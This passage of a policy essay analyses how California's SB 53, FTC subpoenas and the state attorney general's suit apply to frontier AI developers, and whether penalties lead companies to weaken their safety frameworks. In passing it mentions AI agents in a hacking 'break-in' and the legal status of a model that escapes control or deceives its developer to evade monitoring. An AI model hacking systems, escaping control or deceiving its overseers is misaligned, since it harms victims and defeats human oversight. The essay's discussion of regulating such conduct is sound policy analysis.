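SB 53 does not clearly cover the break-in. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. A model that escapes its developer's control counts as one only if someone is hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or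 cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the break-in met each of these conditions.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would test the new law more clearly. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking commitments that California law now made binding. A judge would have to decide what the framework's disputed wording requires, whatever OpenAI believed it meant. But only the attorney general can sue for the fine. Neither Xinhua nor Boone reports a claim under SB 53 in the November suit.

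### How far up the pyramid?

Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid rises from persuasion through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, belongs at the bottom. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

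The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena forces a company to produce evidence that an embedded evaluator could only request. It is not a penalty, but it is a sign that a suit may follow. The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it could treat a broken safety promise as deception without a new AI law.

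California has escalated furthest so far. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, which his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described as part of a continuing inquiry. He sued 47 days later. His complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it engaged constructively. If the complaint is accurate, California did roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend by escalating when a company failed to cooperate.

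American regulators have no equivalent of the top step, because a developer doesn't need a licence to train or sell a model, though a broad injunction might come close. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, a threat severe enough that the Commission may rarely need to carry it out. That power would be hard to use over a late report, but the Commission can fine a company for lesser failures.

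### Will companies promise less?

A developer that faces a penalty for breaking its policy has a reason to promise less in it. Some of the timing is consistent with this incentive. Less than eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its general duty to pause. If Anthropic had kept the duty and then ignored it, California could have argued that it was breaking the law.

But Karnofsky had been pressing for that change since February 2025, seven months before California passed the law, and developers had been loosening their policies since 2024. The fine is also too small to explain much. In the earlier example, a believable promise to pause was worth $100 million to a developer in contracts and new staff, and there was a one-in-five chance it would have to pause. Even if the developer meant to break the promise and was sure to be caught, the expected fine would be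 $200,000, and a calculating firm wouldn't give up $100 million to avoid that.

Larger liabilities could have the effect that the fine lacks. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups are asking a California court for an injunction against five frontier developers. Their complaint relies heavily on warnings by the companies' executives, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A lawyer reading it might well advise a chief executive to stop giving estimates, but would also have to warn a listed company that it could be liable for hiding serious risks from its shareholders.

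Separate compliance documents are better evidence that companies are adapting to the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. A company with two documents can put its ambitions in the voluntary one and promise regulators only what it is sure to do.

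A company may still be legally bound by commitments it puts in a separate, voluntary policy. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the voluntary policy as well as the framework the law requires, so a prosecutor could argue that both bind the company. The law's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it appears in.

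The legal document can also be the stricter one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework rules out releasing a model with unacceptable remaining risk, and it doesn't include the Preparedness Framework's exception for when rivals are careless. The European code requires such a rule and California doesn't, so the rule probably comes from the code.

Somewhat weaker promises may also be worth accepting in exchange for enforcement. If a company will drop a strict pause commitment once it becomes expensive, the commitment protects nobody when it is needed. A modest commitment that the company must keep gives its safety staff a stronger argument in discussions about launch dates, because they can tell executives that the law requires it. But the promise must still require something. A framework full of phrases such as "may utilize" has very little value, even though it is easy to enforce.

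### Setting a minimum

Lawmakers can limit this retreat by requiring some protections regardless of what a company promises. American privacy law moved partly in this direction. In the late 1990s, the FTC began punishing companies that broke their own privacy policies, which gave companies an incentive to write vague ones. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes how the agency's cases gradually established baseline standards that applied beyond a company's own promises.

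Minimum standards for AI are harder to write. Regulators know less than developers about which tests and safeguards work, and a rule may be out of date within months. Anthropic had a similar problem when it found that it couldn't support its own sixfold safety buffer. Companies may also treat the minimum as all they need to do. New York's new office could revise its rules faster than a legislature can, though it will need staff who understand the models. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation is a compromise in which a regulator approves each company's own rules, but California left out the approval step.

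Lawmakers could set some useful minimums without much technical knowledge. For example, California now lets developers publish a loosening of their frameworks up to 30 days after it takes effect, but could require them to publish it 30 days before. If a developer learned that its safeguards would be six weeks late, and each week of delay cost $60 million, it could amend its framework at once under the present rule and save the full $360 million. With 30 days' notice, it would avoid only the last 12 days of delay and save about $103 million, and the public, its staff and the attorney general would have a month to object before the launch.
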